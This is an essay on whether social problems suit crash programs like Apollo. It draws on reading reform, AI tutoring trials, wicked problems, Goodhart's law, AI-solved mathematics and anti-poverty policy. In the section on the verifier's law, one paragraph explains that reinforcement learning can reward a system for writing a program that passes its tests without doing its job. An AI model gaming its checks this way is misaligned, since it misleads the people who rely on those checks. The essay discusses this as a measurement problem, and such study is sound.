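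Phonics was not new in 2013. A national panel had endorsed it in 2000, and the federal government then spent about $1 billion a year on a program called Reading First, which paid schools to use methods the panel had approved. Teachers spent more time on those methods. The official evaluation in 2008 found that first-graders got somewhat better at sounding out words, but it found no significant effect on reading comprehension. Mississippi used broadly similar teaching methods with far less money and seems to have achieved more. The likely reasons are the coaching, the consistent support from state officials, and the pressure that the third-grade test put on schools and parents.

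This partly supports Sarewitz and Nelson, since Mississippi had to work on training, incentives and the organization of schools as well as the method. But they were too pessimistic about whether a government could do this well. The approach also seems to transfer between states better than they would have expected. Louisiana adopted many of the same measures and was the only state whose fourth-grade reading score was significantly higher in 2024 than in 2019.

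AI tutors could help in another way, by putting more of a teacher's know-how into a machine. A system that can hold a conversation is much more flexible than the computer-based lessons Nelson knew. Several randomized trials have tested this:

- De Simone and colleagues ran after-school sessions for secondary pupils in Nigeria in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). After six weeks, the pupils' English scores were about 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of pupils who had no sessions, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The trial cannot separate the chatbot from the extra hours of supervised study.
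- Google and the education company Eedi tested a tutor on 165 British pupils in *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025). When pupils got stuck in mathematics, either a person or the AI helped them by text. Those who had the AI's help went on to solve 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, against 61 percent for those with a human tutor. Human tutors checked every AI message before it was sent, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing.
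- Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish high school students different versions of GPT-4 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). An ordinary chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but they did 17 percent worse than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, though it did not raise exam scores either.

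These results are promising for older students, but none of the trials taught young children to read. They also lasted only weeks or months, which is too short to address Nelson's complaint that the effects of teaching take years to appear. Clear results in education can also mislead. Anyone who had looked only at the practice scores in the Turkish trial would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a success.

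### Is the sorting done in hindsight?

These cases suggest an objection to the moon-and-ghetto argument, which is that people may call a problem social until it has a fix and technical afterwards. Before the new drugs, people often explained obesity by willpower, poverty and the food industry, which made it look like a problem of the ghetto kind. Now that an injection works, people can say obesity was a biological problem all along. If they do label problems this way, the argument can never be wrong, and it can't help anyone decide what to fund.

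This is partly true. "Social" often describes the methods people have tried so far, and a new substance or device can make that description out of date. This can happen even when the original judgment was correct, as with HIV. There was still no effective vaccine in 2026, which fits Yaqub's account of why one is so hard to make. But in a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received the drug lenacapavir twice a year caught the virus. Anyone who scored only vaccines would have missed this other way to prevent infection.

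Not every social problem needs a new invention, however. Researchers had a fairly good technique for teaching reading more than a decade before Mississippi used it, and much of the difficulty was getting thousands of teachers to use it well. With batteries, Almudi and colleagues misjudged how far an existing technology could grow, but nobody thought the main obstacle was social.

Nelson and Sarewitz could also defend their record by saying they warned only against expecting success "in the short or medium term". Nelson wrote about obesity 19 years before Wegovy reached the market, and a prediction that no powerful drug would arrive within ten years would have been correct. But they didn't say how many years they meant, so almost any success can count as long-term.

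The argument supports a firmer prediction when people apply it to methods instead of problems: spending much more on a method that fails the rules will bring little improvement. Look AHEAD, an obesity trial that the American government funded from 2001, is a good test. It enrolled 5,145 people with diabetes and gave one group years of intensive help with diet and exercise. That group lost 8.6 percent of its weight in the first year, but by the end it was only 6.0 percent below its starting weight, against 3.5 percent for the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the program was not preventing heart attacks or strokes. Reading First had a larger budget and was similarly disappointing. In both cases, officials who applied the rules would have had fair warning about the method they were paying for.

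Even this narrower version depends on who does the scoring. Almudi and colleagues considered the right method but underrated it, partly because they relied on old evidence. A proper test would ask specialists to score many methods now and give a date by which they expect each to succeed or fail, then have someone else compare those predictions with the results. Nobody seems to have done this for the three rules. A panel asked about obesity in 2002 could have given diets a low score with some confidence, but it could not have scored a weekly injection that did not yet exist. That is a reason to fund a broad search for new treatments, which costs much less than a crash program and does not need a deadline.

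## Clear criteria of success

The practice scores in the Turkish chatbot trial showed that a program needs more than a clear number. People who ask for a clear criterion of success may want to know when they have reached the goal, to measure their progress toward it, or to agree that they are measuring the right thing.

Apollo's managers had all three. Anyone could see whether astronauts had landed and come home. Test flights showed how far the program had got, and in May 1969 Apollo 10 carried its crew to within ten miles of the moon's surface. Hardly anyone disputed what would count as a landing, though Americans did argue about whether one was worth the money.

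Other problems offer only one of these. Mathematicians have waited more than 160 years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. They know what a proof would have to do, but they cannot tell how close they are to one, and confirming the hypothesis in more than ten trillion cases has not helped much. In schools, a reading test measures progress every year, but no score marks the end of the job, and parents who all want well-educated children disagree about how much of an education the test measures.

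### Rittel and Webber's wicked problems

Many social problems seem to offer none of the three. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky and stubborn rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at Berkeley, where Ida Hoos was criticizing the aerospace studies at about the same time. The planning scholar Andreas Skaburskis later traced the term "wicked" to a Berkeley seminar on how the space program's technology might help cities.

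They listed ten properties, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Four are about stating the problem. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, it is essentially unique, and it can look like a symptom of some other problem. People can also explain it in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy they try.
- Three are about knowing whether anyone has solved it. It has no stopping rule, its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no immediate or final test shows whether a solution worked.
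- The rest are about trial and error. Every attempt has lasting consequences, nobody can list all the possible solutions, and planners have "no right to be wrong", because they are responsible for what their plans do to people.

Street crime was one of their examples. Different people blame it on too few police, too many police, guns, weak laws or a lack of opportunity.

To illustrate "no stopping rule", suppose a city with 10,000 robberies a year hires more police and puts up street lights, and the next year the number falls to 8,000. A fall to 5,000 would be better, and even a year without robberies would leave burglaries, assaults and residents too nervous to use the park. The mayor never reaches a point like checkmate, where a chess player can stop looking for a solution. The city will stop when it runs out of money or patience, or when something else seems more urgent, none of which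 means it has solved street crime.

The mayor also wants to know whether the new policy worked. Robberies might have fallen that year anyway, or the robbers might have moved to the next town. Even if the policy prevented 2,000 robberies, the extra police will probably have arrested more teenagers. Some of them will have trouble finding jobs and may commit more crimes in their twenties. Such effects can take a decade or two to appear and could outweigh the early gain, so the mayor can never declare the result final. A shopkeeper may also judge the policy differently from a teenager whom the police stop every week, even if they agree on the facts.

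### Whether wickedness is a matter of degree

Criminologists can answer more of the mayor's questions than this suggests. In 2016 New York City put bright temporary lights in randomly selected public housing developments, and Chalfin and colleagues estimated that the lights cut serious outdoor crime at night by about 36 percent. In 2019 Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of "hot spots" policing, which sends extra officers to the few places with the most crime. Crime usually fell in those places, and nearby crime was more likely to fall than to rise. These findings won't let any city eliminate crime, but they are real tests of particular solutions, and they took months or a few years rather than decades.

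Several political scientists have concluded that wickedness comes in degrees. B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that many problems called wicked do not meet a strict reading of the definition. The same year, John Alford and Brian Head proposed grading problems by how well people understand them and their possible solutions, and by how much the people involved disagree or refuse to cooperate. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further in 2019 and rejected the division into wicked and tame problems, partly because they thought it relied on an idealized picture of natural science.

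The label can also become an excuse, because an official who calls homelessness a wicked problem has a ready explanation if the city's program fails. Similarly, the psychologist Karl Weick argued in 1984 that describing social problems on a huge scale overwhelms people and discourages them from doing what they could.

Defenders answer that this misuses the idea, because Rittel and Webber did not tell planners to give up. They wanted planning to become a process of argument in which participants gradually work out both what the problem is and what to do about it. They also thought it was morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, and California's six-month crime study gives some idea of what worried them. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf accept that nobody can measure the distance to a final solution that doesn't exist. They recommend looking for "small wins", which are modest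 but real improvements that people can build on.

The critics seem right that wickedness is a matter of degree, since a problem can have some of the ten properties without the others. Crime has no stopping rule, for example, but researchers can test whether street lights reduce it. Tests are probably more important to a crash program than a stopping rule, because its managers have to know which approaches to drop. But somebody still has to choose which piece of the problem to test. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel et al., 2024) considers whether its ten problems, which range from aligning AI systems' goals with human ones to managing geopolitical disruption, are wicked, and concludes that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of them. That hope is reasonable, but a sharpened problem is easier partly because it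 leaves things out, and those may be the things people cared about.

### Goodhart's law

A measure that works well can stop working once people's jobs depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies much more widely. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

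Suppose the mayor orders the police to cut recorded robberies by 20 percent. 60 percent of victims report the crime, and officers record 90 percent of those reports. The table shows the starting year and two ways the next year could go.

| | Robberies committed | Robberies victims report | Robberies police record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Officers record fewer reports | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,320 |
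| Crime falls and more victims report it | 9,000 | 6,750 | 6,075 |

In the second row, officers write up some robberies as thefts or lost property, so they record only 72 percent of reported robberies as robberies. The police meet the target exactly, but the number of victims has not changed. In the third row, the police have prevented a tenth of all robberies and earned enough trust that 75 percent of victims report the crime. Recorded robberies are therefore 12.5 percent higher than before, and the mayor may fire the chief.

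Something like the case in the second row happened in England and Wales. Police inspectors estimated in 2014 that forces were failing to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. Earlier that year, a parliamentary committee had warned that targets gave officers a reason to misrecord crime. The inspectors also found poor supervision and officers who did not know the recording rules, so targets were not the only cause.

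One remedy is a measure that the people under pressure cannot manipulate. A large survey in England and Wales asks residents whether they have been victims of crime, and police officers can improve its results only by preventing crime. The federal reading test that showed Mississippi's gains has a similar advantage. But independent measures are usually slower and less detailed. A national survey reaches too few people in any one neighborhood to show a local commander whether last month's patrols worked.

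Crash programs are especially exposed to Goodhart's law because they attach a lot of money and a deadline to a stated target. Apollo avoided this problem because contractors couldn't put a man on the moon by changing how they measured success. A program to raise test scores within five years would be vulnerable, since schools could raise scores without students learning more.

### The verifier's law

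The value of a good check has become unusually easy to see in AI research. Jason Wei's July 2025 post *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Someone can quickly write a page of confident factual claims that a fact-checker may need all day to go through.

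Wei, who is an AI researcher, proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The reason lies in a method called reinforcement learning. The system makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it makes more attempts like the ones that scored well. This works best if five things are true:

1. There is an objectively right answer, or at least people agree on what a good one is.
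2. Checking an attempt takes seconds.
3. The checker can handle a great many attempts at once.
4. The score closely follows the real quality of the attempt.
5. The score can rank attempts, rather than only pass or fail them.

People can sometimes create these conditions. A set of tests for a computer program, or an answer key for a mathematics competition, takes effort to prepare but makes every later check easy.

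Wei's list is close to Richard Nelson's claim that fields advance when experiments give quick and reliable feedback, although a training run can use far more feedback than any surgeon or teacher gets in a career. Wei also predicted, more boldly, that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. This is hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI needs more time. The claim about training is easier to test, by comparing how fast AI improves at tasks that are easier and harder to check.

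Goodhart's law applies to the fourth condition. Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a measure than any mayor could. If a program can pass its tests without doing its job, a system that makes enough attempts may write one that does, and training will then reward it. This is one reason people disagree about whether alignment can be measured well enough to train for.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

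The most striking evidence for Wei's view comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

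Counterexamples, single cases that show a conjecture is false, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample is often simpler to check than a general proof, so AI does not seem to have merely found the easy kind of answer.

Open problems in mathematics meet most of Wei's conditions very well. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer will then check every step. There is no natural way to score an incomplete proof, however, so being able to rank attempts is probably helpful rather than essential.

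Mistakes in mathematics also come to light quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company had already withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. By contrast, a school district that adopts a poor reading method may take years to find out.

Even when a proof is easy to check, someone has to state the problem properly first. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one for a public list. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but a person has to judge whether that is the statement mathematicians cared about. So even mathematics has a little of the trouble formulating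 problems that Rittel and Webber described, though one careful expert can usually clear it up.

The count of 32 leaves out failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that AI companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom the ones they don't, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". They gave five AI systems the same 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. The best system solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four solved none. OpenAI did give a denominator in October, reporting that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved roughly 6 percent of all the problems it tried.

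A low success rate is not a serious obstacle when results are easy to check, because mathematicians can discard failed proofs and keep the valid ones. In surgery or city planning, people have to live with each failure. As djbinder notes, a theorem also stays proven, so each success adds permanently to the total. By contrast, a city that cuts robberies this year has to do it again next year.

The clear criterion was only part of the reason for this success, however. Mathematicians could recognize a correct proof long before 2026, though checking one might take months, and famous problems still stayed open for decades. AI greatly increased the supply of good attempts. The clear criterion explains why so many of those attempts became results, and probably also why AI companies put so much effort into mathematics.

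### A growing backlog in the laboratory

Scientists who need physical experiments have had a different experience. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI had affected their work. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data.

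Checking also takes up some of the time AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who co-led the study, contrasted a proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a prediction about what a protein does. To check the prediction, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Robots can run some chemistry experiments, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that work with animals is much harder to automate.

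A growing backlog does not show that science has slowed down. Imagine a laboratory that used to come up with 30 hypotheses a year and test 20, so its backlog grew by 10. With AI, it comes up with 60 and tests 25. Its backlog now grows by 35 a year even though it tests more than before, and if AI helps it choose the best 25, it may be discovering a good deal more. The survey also relied on scientists' own impressions and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. It is therefore weak evidence about how fast scientists are making discoveries, though it is good evidence that testing has become the bottleneck for many of them.

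The contrast with mathematics fits Wei's law, since scientists in both fields have access to similar AI systems, and these have helped most where results are easiest to check. But mathematics has other advantages. A failed proof wastes some computing time, while a failed drug trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and harm patients. Theorems don't need regulatory approval. They also rarely face the opposition that a carbon tax or a new police station does, because few people lose money or power when a conjecture turns out to be true. Neither the mathematics count nor the survey can separate the effect of easy checking from the effects of these other advantages.

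They also give little information about whether people agree on the measure. A biologist with a long backlog often knows exactly what result would confirm each hypothesis and lacks only the time and equipment to get it. More laboratories and better robots could shorten that wait, but they would not help a school board whose members disagree about what children should learn. Rittel and Webber were mostly writing about this kind of disagreement.

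Mathematicians have begun to argue about what they should be counting. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Saunders (2026) reports in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a letter in September 2026 arguing that AI companies were optimizing for the wrong thing.

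This looks like another case of Goodhart's law. When only people could solve famous problems, a solution nearly always meant that somebody had understood something new, so counting solutions was a fair way to measure understanding. Now an AI system can produce a correct proof, and Lean can check it, before anyone has understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers would find some.

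## Agreement on ends

The Fields medalists who criticized the AI companies disagreed with them about what mathematics is for. They did not claim that the new proofs were wrong, and a proof checker cannot settle a disagreement about purpose. A program can have a bounded goal, a workable technique and a reliable test and still fail because the people it depends on want different things.

### Disagreeing about goals and disagreeing about causes

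In 1959 the sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden, writing about how organizations make decisions, distinguished disputes about goals from disputes about facts. Members of a group may or may not agree on the outcome they want, and they may or may not agree on what would bring it about. Thompson and Tuden thought each of the four resulting situations called for a different way of deciding.

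| | People agree on the goal | People disagree on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree on what causes what** | *Computation*: Apollo, childhood vaccination | *Compromise*: abortion policy |
| **They disagree on what causes what** | *Judgment*: the search for an HIV vaccine | *Inspiration*: urban poverty |

Under computation, a group can leave the decision to specialists, because the remaining work is technical. Apollo didn't quite fit this description at first, because in 1961 NASA's engineers disagreed about whether to fly one huge rocket straight to the moon, assemble a spacecraft in earth orbit, or send a small lander down from a ship orbiting the moon. They all wanted the same landing, so they could compare the options by weight, cost and schedule, and in 1962 NASA chose the small lander.

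Abortion is the reverse. Doctors know what the procedure does, and both sides mostly accept their account. People dispute some facts, such as how a ban affects women's health, but resolving those disputes would not settle whether a fetus has a right to life. More research funding would therefore help little, and legislators have to bargain or outvote one another.

People disagree about both ends and causes when it comes to urban poverty. One voter wants less crime, another wants higher incomes and a third wants an end to segregated housing. Voters who want the same thing may still blame different causes. Thompson and Tuden called this combination of disagreements "inspiration" because a group facing it may have to wait for a new idea, or for a leader persuasive enough to unite it.

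Uncertainty about causes can also make it harder to agree on goals. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's suggestion, from a 1967 book, that an organization relying on judgment in more areas will have a larger ruling coalition. If nobody can calculate the answer, more people have a claim to be consulted, and they bring their own goals.

Two Dutch policy scholars, Matthijs Hisschemöller and Robert Hoppe, later drew up a similar table for public policy. *Sustainability assessment as problem structuring* (Dijk, de Kraker and colleagues, 2017) explains that a problem in this table is "structured" when people agree on what to achieve and the means are available and uncontested, and "unstructured" when both the ends and the means are in dispute. The version in Hoppe and Turnbull's *The politicality of problem structuring* also has two middle types, one where people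 agree on values but knowledge is uncertain, and one where knowledge is fairly certain but values conflict.

This improves on the older table in two ways. First, it considers the quality of the available knowledge. People can agree about causes and be wrong, as doctors were when they blamed most stomach ulcers on stress rather than bacteria, and a crash program built on such a consensus would fail however united its backers were. Second, it allows a problem's place in the table to change. Hoppe and Turnbull argue that the same problem may look unstructured now and structured later, depending on what people learn and who has the power to define it.

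They also warn that officials are drawn to structured problems, because government departments can work on them, and that officials may define a problem as structured by ignoring people who disagree. For example, a city that defines the trouble with its schools as low reading scores may do nothing for parents who complained about segregation or violence.

### Whose agreement Apollo had

Apollo did not have agreement on ends if that means most of the public wanted the program. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the 1960s onward and found that a majority of Americans consistently thought Apollo was not worth its cost. The one exception was a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when only 53 percent thought it was. More than half favored sending people to the moon in just one survey, in October 1965. Throughout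 the decade, 45 to 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space.

Launius cautions that answers to questions about spending depend heavily on the wording. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, 16 percent wanted to increase it, and about half were content with it or had no opinion, which suggests tolerance more than hostility. But when pollsters asked people to compare programs, spaceflight regularly came near the top of the list for cuts, and most people preferred to spend the money on job training or on reducing pollution or poverty.

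Experts and politicians were also divided. Scientific American reports that many scientists and military leaders opposed human spaceflight. In 1964 Amitai Etzioni, who later argued for technical fixes to social problems, published a book against the moon program called *The Moon-Doggle*. The Space Review's *Coping with the closing* says that the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly and a retired admiral, Chester Ward, soon borrowed the word to make the opposite complaint, that the money should have gone to military space programs.

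Apollo survived this because it needed few people's consent. Launius thinks a space program requires the active agreement of political leaders and at least the acquiescence of everyone else. He later went further, concluding in the abstract of a 2018 article that public support mattered less to NASA than most writers had assumed, and that a small base of supporters had carried its work forward (reprinted in Cowing 2018, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*).

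### Those who pay and those who must change

A narrower version of the condition requires agreement only from the people who pay for a program and the people who have to change their behavior. Apollo fits this well, since Congress paid and few outsiders had to change anything. When Congress became less willing to pay, NASA's budget shrank, and in 1970 NASA dropped the last three planned landings.

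Vaccination shows how hard the second half of the condition can be to meet. Measles spreads so easily that about 95 percent of people must be immune to prevent outbreaks. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5 percent of American kindergartners had received both doses of the vaccine, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 cases, the most in over three decades. A few percent of parents can keep measles in circulation, whereas Apollo could go ahead even though half the country thought it a waste of money. A vaccination program that falls short of its goal can still do a great deal of good, because the vaccine protects most children who get it.

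People also have to be able to do what a policy requires. Hoppe (2018), in *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, recommends that planners put themselves in the place of those who will have to change and consider whether they are capable and willing. His example is the Dutch attempt to introduce market incentives into health insurance. Its planners vastly overestimated how ready people were to shop around for cheaper insurance and how good they would be at it, so the reform could disappoint even if everyone wanted lower premiums.

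There are exceptions in both directions. People who neither pay nor change their habits can sometimes stop a program, as zoning boards and neighbors did when they resisted Operation Breakthrough's factory-built homes. And sometimes a government doesn't need agreement. In 1966 the U.S. government told hospitals they would receive no money from Medicare, the new insurance program for older people, if they segregated patients by race. More than a thousand hospitals integrated within months, many of them in places where local leaders had fought integration for years.

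Medicare could do this because hospitals badly needed its money and inspectors could walk through a ward and see who was in the beds. Making a reluctant teacher notice which child doesn't understand the lesson would be much harder. So the condition is better understood as a need for cooperation, which a government can get by persuasion, payment or force. Force works best where the result is easy to check.

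Stated like this, the condition is as easy to apply in hindsight as the division of problems into social and technical ones, since almost any failed program had somebody who didn't cooperate. Before a program begins, a planner therefore has to list the people whose cooperation it needs. For Apollo that list would have been short: the president, the leaders of Congress, NASA and its contractors.

### Did the ghetto ever get its Apollo?

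The strongest reason to doubt the moon-and-ghetto argument is that the country gave NASA what it asked for and gave the ghetto much less, so nobody knows what a comparable effort there would have achieved. Maher (2018) recounts in *Grounding the Space Race* that Ralph Abernathy's 1969 protest at the launch site was about national priorities, and the budgets provide considerable support for his case.

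President Johnson declared a War on Poverty in January 1964, and Congress created the Office of Economic Opportunity that summer to run its new programs, including Head Start and job training. These are the relevant sums in the dollars of the time:

| | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, fiscal years 1965–69 | $13 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Office of Economic Opportunity, fiscal years 1965–69 | nearly $8 billion | $1.5 billion |
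| Freedom Budget, proposed for 1967–76 | $185 billion | $18.5 billion |

About 33 million Americans were poor in 1965, so the new agency had roughly $45 a year for each of them. It also had to spread its money over the whole country, including rural areas. Model Cities, a separate program meant to rebuild the worst city districts, began as a plan to concentrate money on a few places, but by the time it had enough votes in Congress, it was on its way to covering 150 cities. NASA's supporters could also spread contracts around the country to win votes, but all the contractors were working on the same spacecraft.

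The Freedom Budget was the closest thing to a proposal for an Apollo program against poverty. The labor leader A. Philip Randolph and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin published it in the fall of 1966. It aimed to abolish poverty in ten years through jobs for everyone who could work, a guaranteed income for those who could not, and large programs of housing, schooling and health care. One year of it would have cost almost as much as all of Apollo, by the lower of NASA's two totals. It relied on economic growth to cover the cost without higher taxes or cuts in defense. Congress never adopted it. The war in Vietnam was taking a growing share of the budget, the Democrats lost 47 seats in the House that November, and some people on the left rejected the plan because it didn't cut military spending.

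The government also helped the poor outside the new agencies, through Social Security, Medicare and welfare payments. Counting these, federal spending that reached the poor was already several times what the country spent on Apollo. Some of it worked very well. The official poverty rate among older Americans fell from 35 percent in 1959 to about 15 percent in the mid-1970s, largely because Congress raised Social Security benefits. The government knew how to mail checks, and most voters thought retired people deserved them.

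In January 1964 the Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff Richard Nelson had left the year before, estimated that about $11 billion a year would bring every poor family up to the poverty line. The council did not recommend this, for reasons that concerned ends as much as means. It thought that handing out the money would leave most of the causes of poverty in place, and that Americans wanted to earn a decent living by their own efforts.

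Money is less certain to help with schools, but Kansas City, Missouri, came close to testing whether it does. After a federal court found in the 1980s that the city's schools were still segregated, the judge ordered a program that cost about $2 billion over a dozen years. When voters refused to pay for it, the judge nearly doubled the local property tax. The district built elaborate schools to attract white pupils from the suburbs, but few came, and black pupils' test scores barely improved. The case is weaker evidence against spending than it may seem, because much of the money went to buildings and the main purpose was integration, which many of the families did not want.

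Broader evidence is more favorable to school spending. In a 2016 study of court-ordered changes in school funding across the United States, the economists Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico found that spending 10 percent more on pupils throughout their 12 years of school raised their adult wages by about 7 percent. So the critics are right that the country underspent on the ghetto, and more money would probably have helped even its schools. But the benefit took decades to appear, and no official could have promised it by a set date, so it supports steady funding better than it supports a moonshot.

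### The child tax credit of 2021

The United States once made a sudden, expensive attempt to reduce child poverty. In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from a maximum of $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also extended the full amount to parents with little or no income. Previously, roughly a third of children were in families that earned too little to get all of it. Half the money arrived in monthly payments from July to December. The expansion cost roughly $100 billion and lasted one year.

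The best measure of its effect is the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts tax credits and benefits such as food stamps as income and subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working.

| Year | Children in poverty, supplemental measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.6% |
| 2020 | 9.7% |
| 2021 | 5.2% |
| 2022 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 13.7% |
| 2024 | 13.4% |

The expanded tax credit was only part of the reason child poverty fell in 2021, because the government also sent most households emergency payments during the pandemic. The Census Bureau estimated that without the expansion, the child poverty rate that year would have been 8.1 percent. By that estimate, the expansion kept about 2.1 million children out of poverty. The older official measure, which ignores tax credits, barely changed, falling from about 16 percent to 15.

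The government, then, knew how to raise poor families' incomes. It needed no invention and no change in how families lived, and it had results within months. Congress let the credit's expansion lapse anyway. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, wanted the credit to go only to parents who worked.

Part of the dispute was about facts. Under the old rules, a single mother of two school-age children would have received no credit if she stayed at home and $1,875 if she took a job paying $15,000 a year. Under the new rules, she received $6,000 either way. She was better off in both cases, but the credit no longer gave her a reason to work. A separate credit for low-paid workers still did, and was worth nearly $6,000 to her.

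The economists Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues predicted in 2021 that a permanent version would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working. They estimated that child poverty would then fall by 22 percent, rather than the 34 percent expected if nobody changed their behavior. Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues later found no significant drop in parents' employment in 2021. This is reassuring but does not refute the prediction, since few parents would give up a job over payments due to end in six months.

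Better evidence would not have ended the argument. Even on Corinth and Meyer's figures, the credit would have reduced child poverty by more than a fifth, and someone who cares mainly about children's living standards could accept that fewer parents would work. Someone who thinks parents should work if they can might oppose the credit even if no parent quit. In Thompson and Tuden's table, child poverty, measured by income, belongs much closer to abortion policy than to urban poverty as a whole.

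### Baby's First Years

Many supporters of cash payments hoped the money would both raise incomes and help poor children's brains and abilities develop, since these children tend to start school well behind others. Because poor families differ from richer ones in many ways besides income, Baby's First Years, a large American trial, was designed to isolate the effect of the money.

In 2018 and 2019 researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in hospitals in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities of Minnesota, shortly after they gave birth. They randomly assigned 400 of the mothers to receive $333 a month on a debit card and the other 600 to receive $20. The mothers could spend the money however they liked. For a typical family in the trial, the larger gift raised income by nearly a fifth.

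The first results were encouraging. In early 2022, just after the expanded tax credit lapsed, Sonya Troller-Renfree and colleagues reported that one-year-olds in the $333 group showed more of the fast brain activity that other studies had linked to language and thinking. News reports presented this as evidence that cash changes babies' brains. But the pandemic had limited the measurements to fewer than half the children, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they made.

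Kimberly Noble and colleagues reported in 2025 that the larger payments had no significant effect on children's language, self-control, behavior problems or brain activity at age four. Mothers in the $333 group had spent somewhat more money on their children and more time on activities such as reading to them, so the money did reach the children.

Both groups in the trial received thousands of dollars in pandemic payments, including the expanded tax credit, so the difference between their cash gifts mattered less. Inflation reduced the value of the gift, and the trial was too small to detect a very small effect. Some benefits may take much longer to appear. Hilary Hoynes and colleagues found in 2016 that poor children who had access to food stamps in the program's early years were healthier as adults. Still, anyone who expected $333 a month to produce clear gains by age four was wrong.

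The trial also offers limited evidence on the dispute about work. Mothers who received the larger gift worked about as much overall as the others, which suggests that a few thousand dollars a year does not lead many parents to quit. But a mother in the trial kept her gift whether or not she had a job, and her tax credits stayed the same as everyone else's. Corinth and Meyer were mostly worried about taking away a reward for working, which the trial did not do.

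Poverty therefore includes at least two problems that need separate places in the table. Legislators can be confident that cash will help poor families pay the rent and buy food, so the only obstacle is disagreement about who deserves it. Spending meant to help children reach kindergarten with larger vocabularies may face less opposition, because almost everyone wants that, but legislators don't yet know what kind of spending would achieve it.

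## The case that AI risk is an engineering problem

Much of the risk from advanced AI looks more like a fault in a rocket than like a failing school. Engineers build AI systems, and a company can run thousands of identical copies of one. Researchers might learn how to remove a system's tendency to pursue the wrong aim, and the repair would then work in every copy, whoever was using it. People who see the risk this way have asked governments several times for a crash program.

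### Calls for a Manhattan Project

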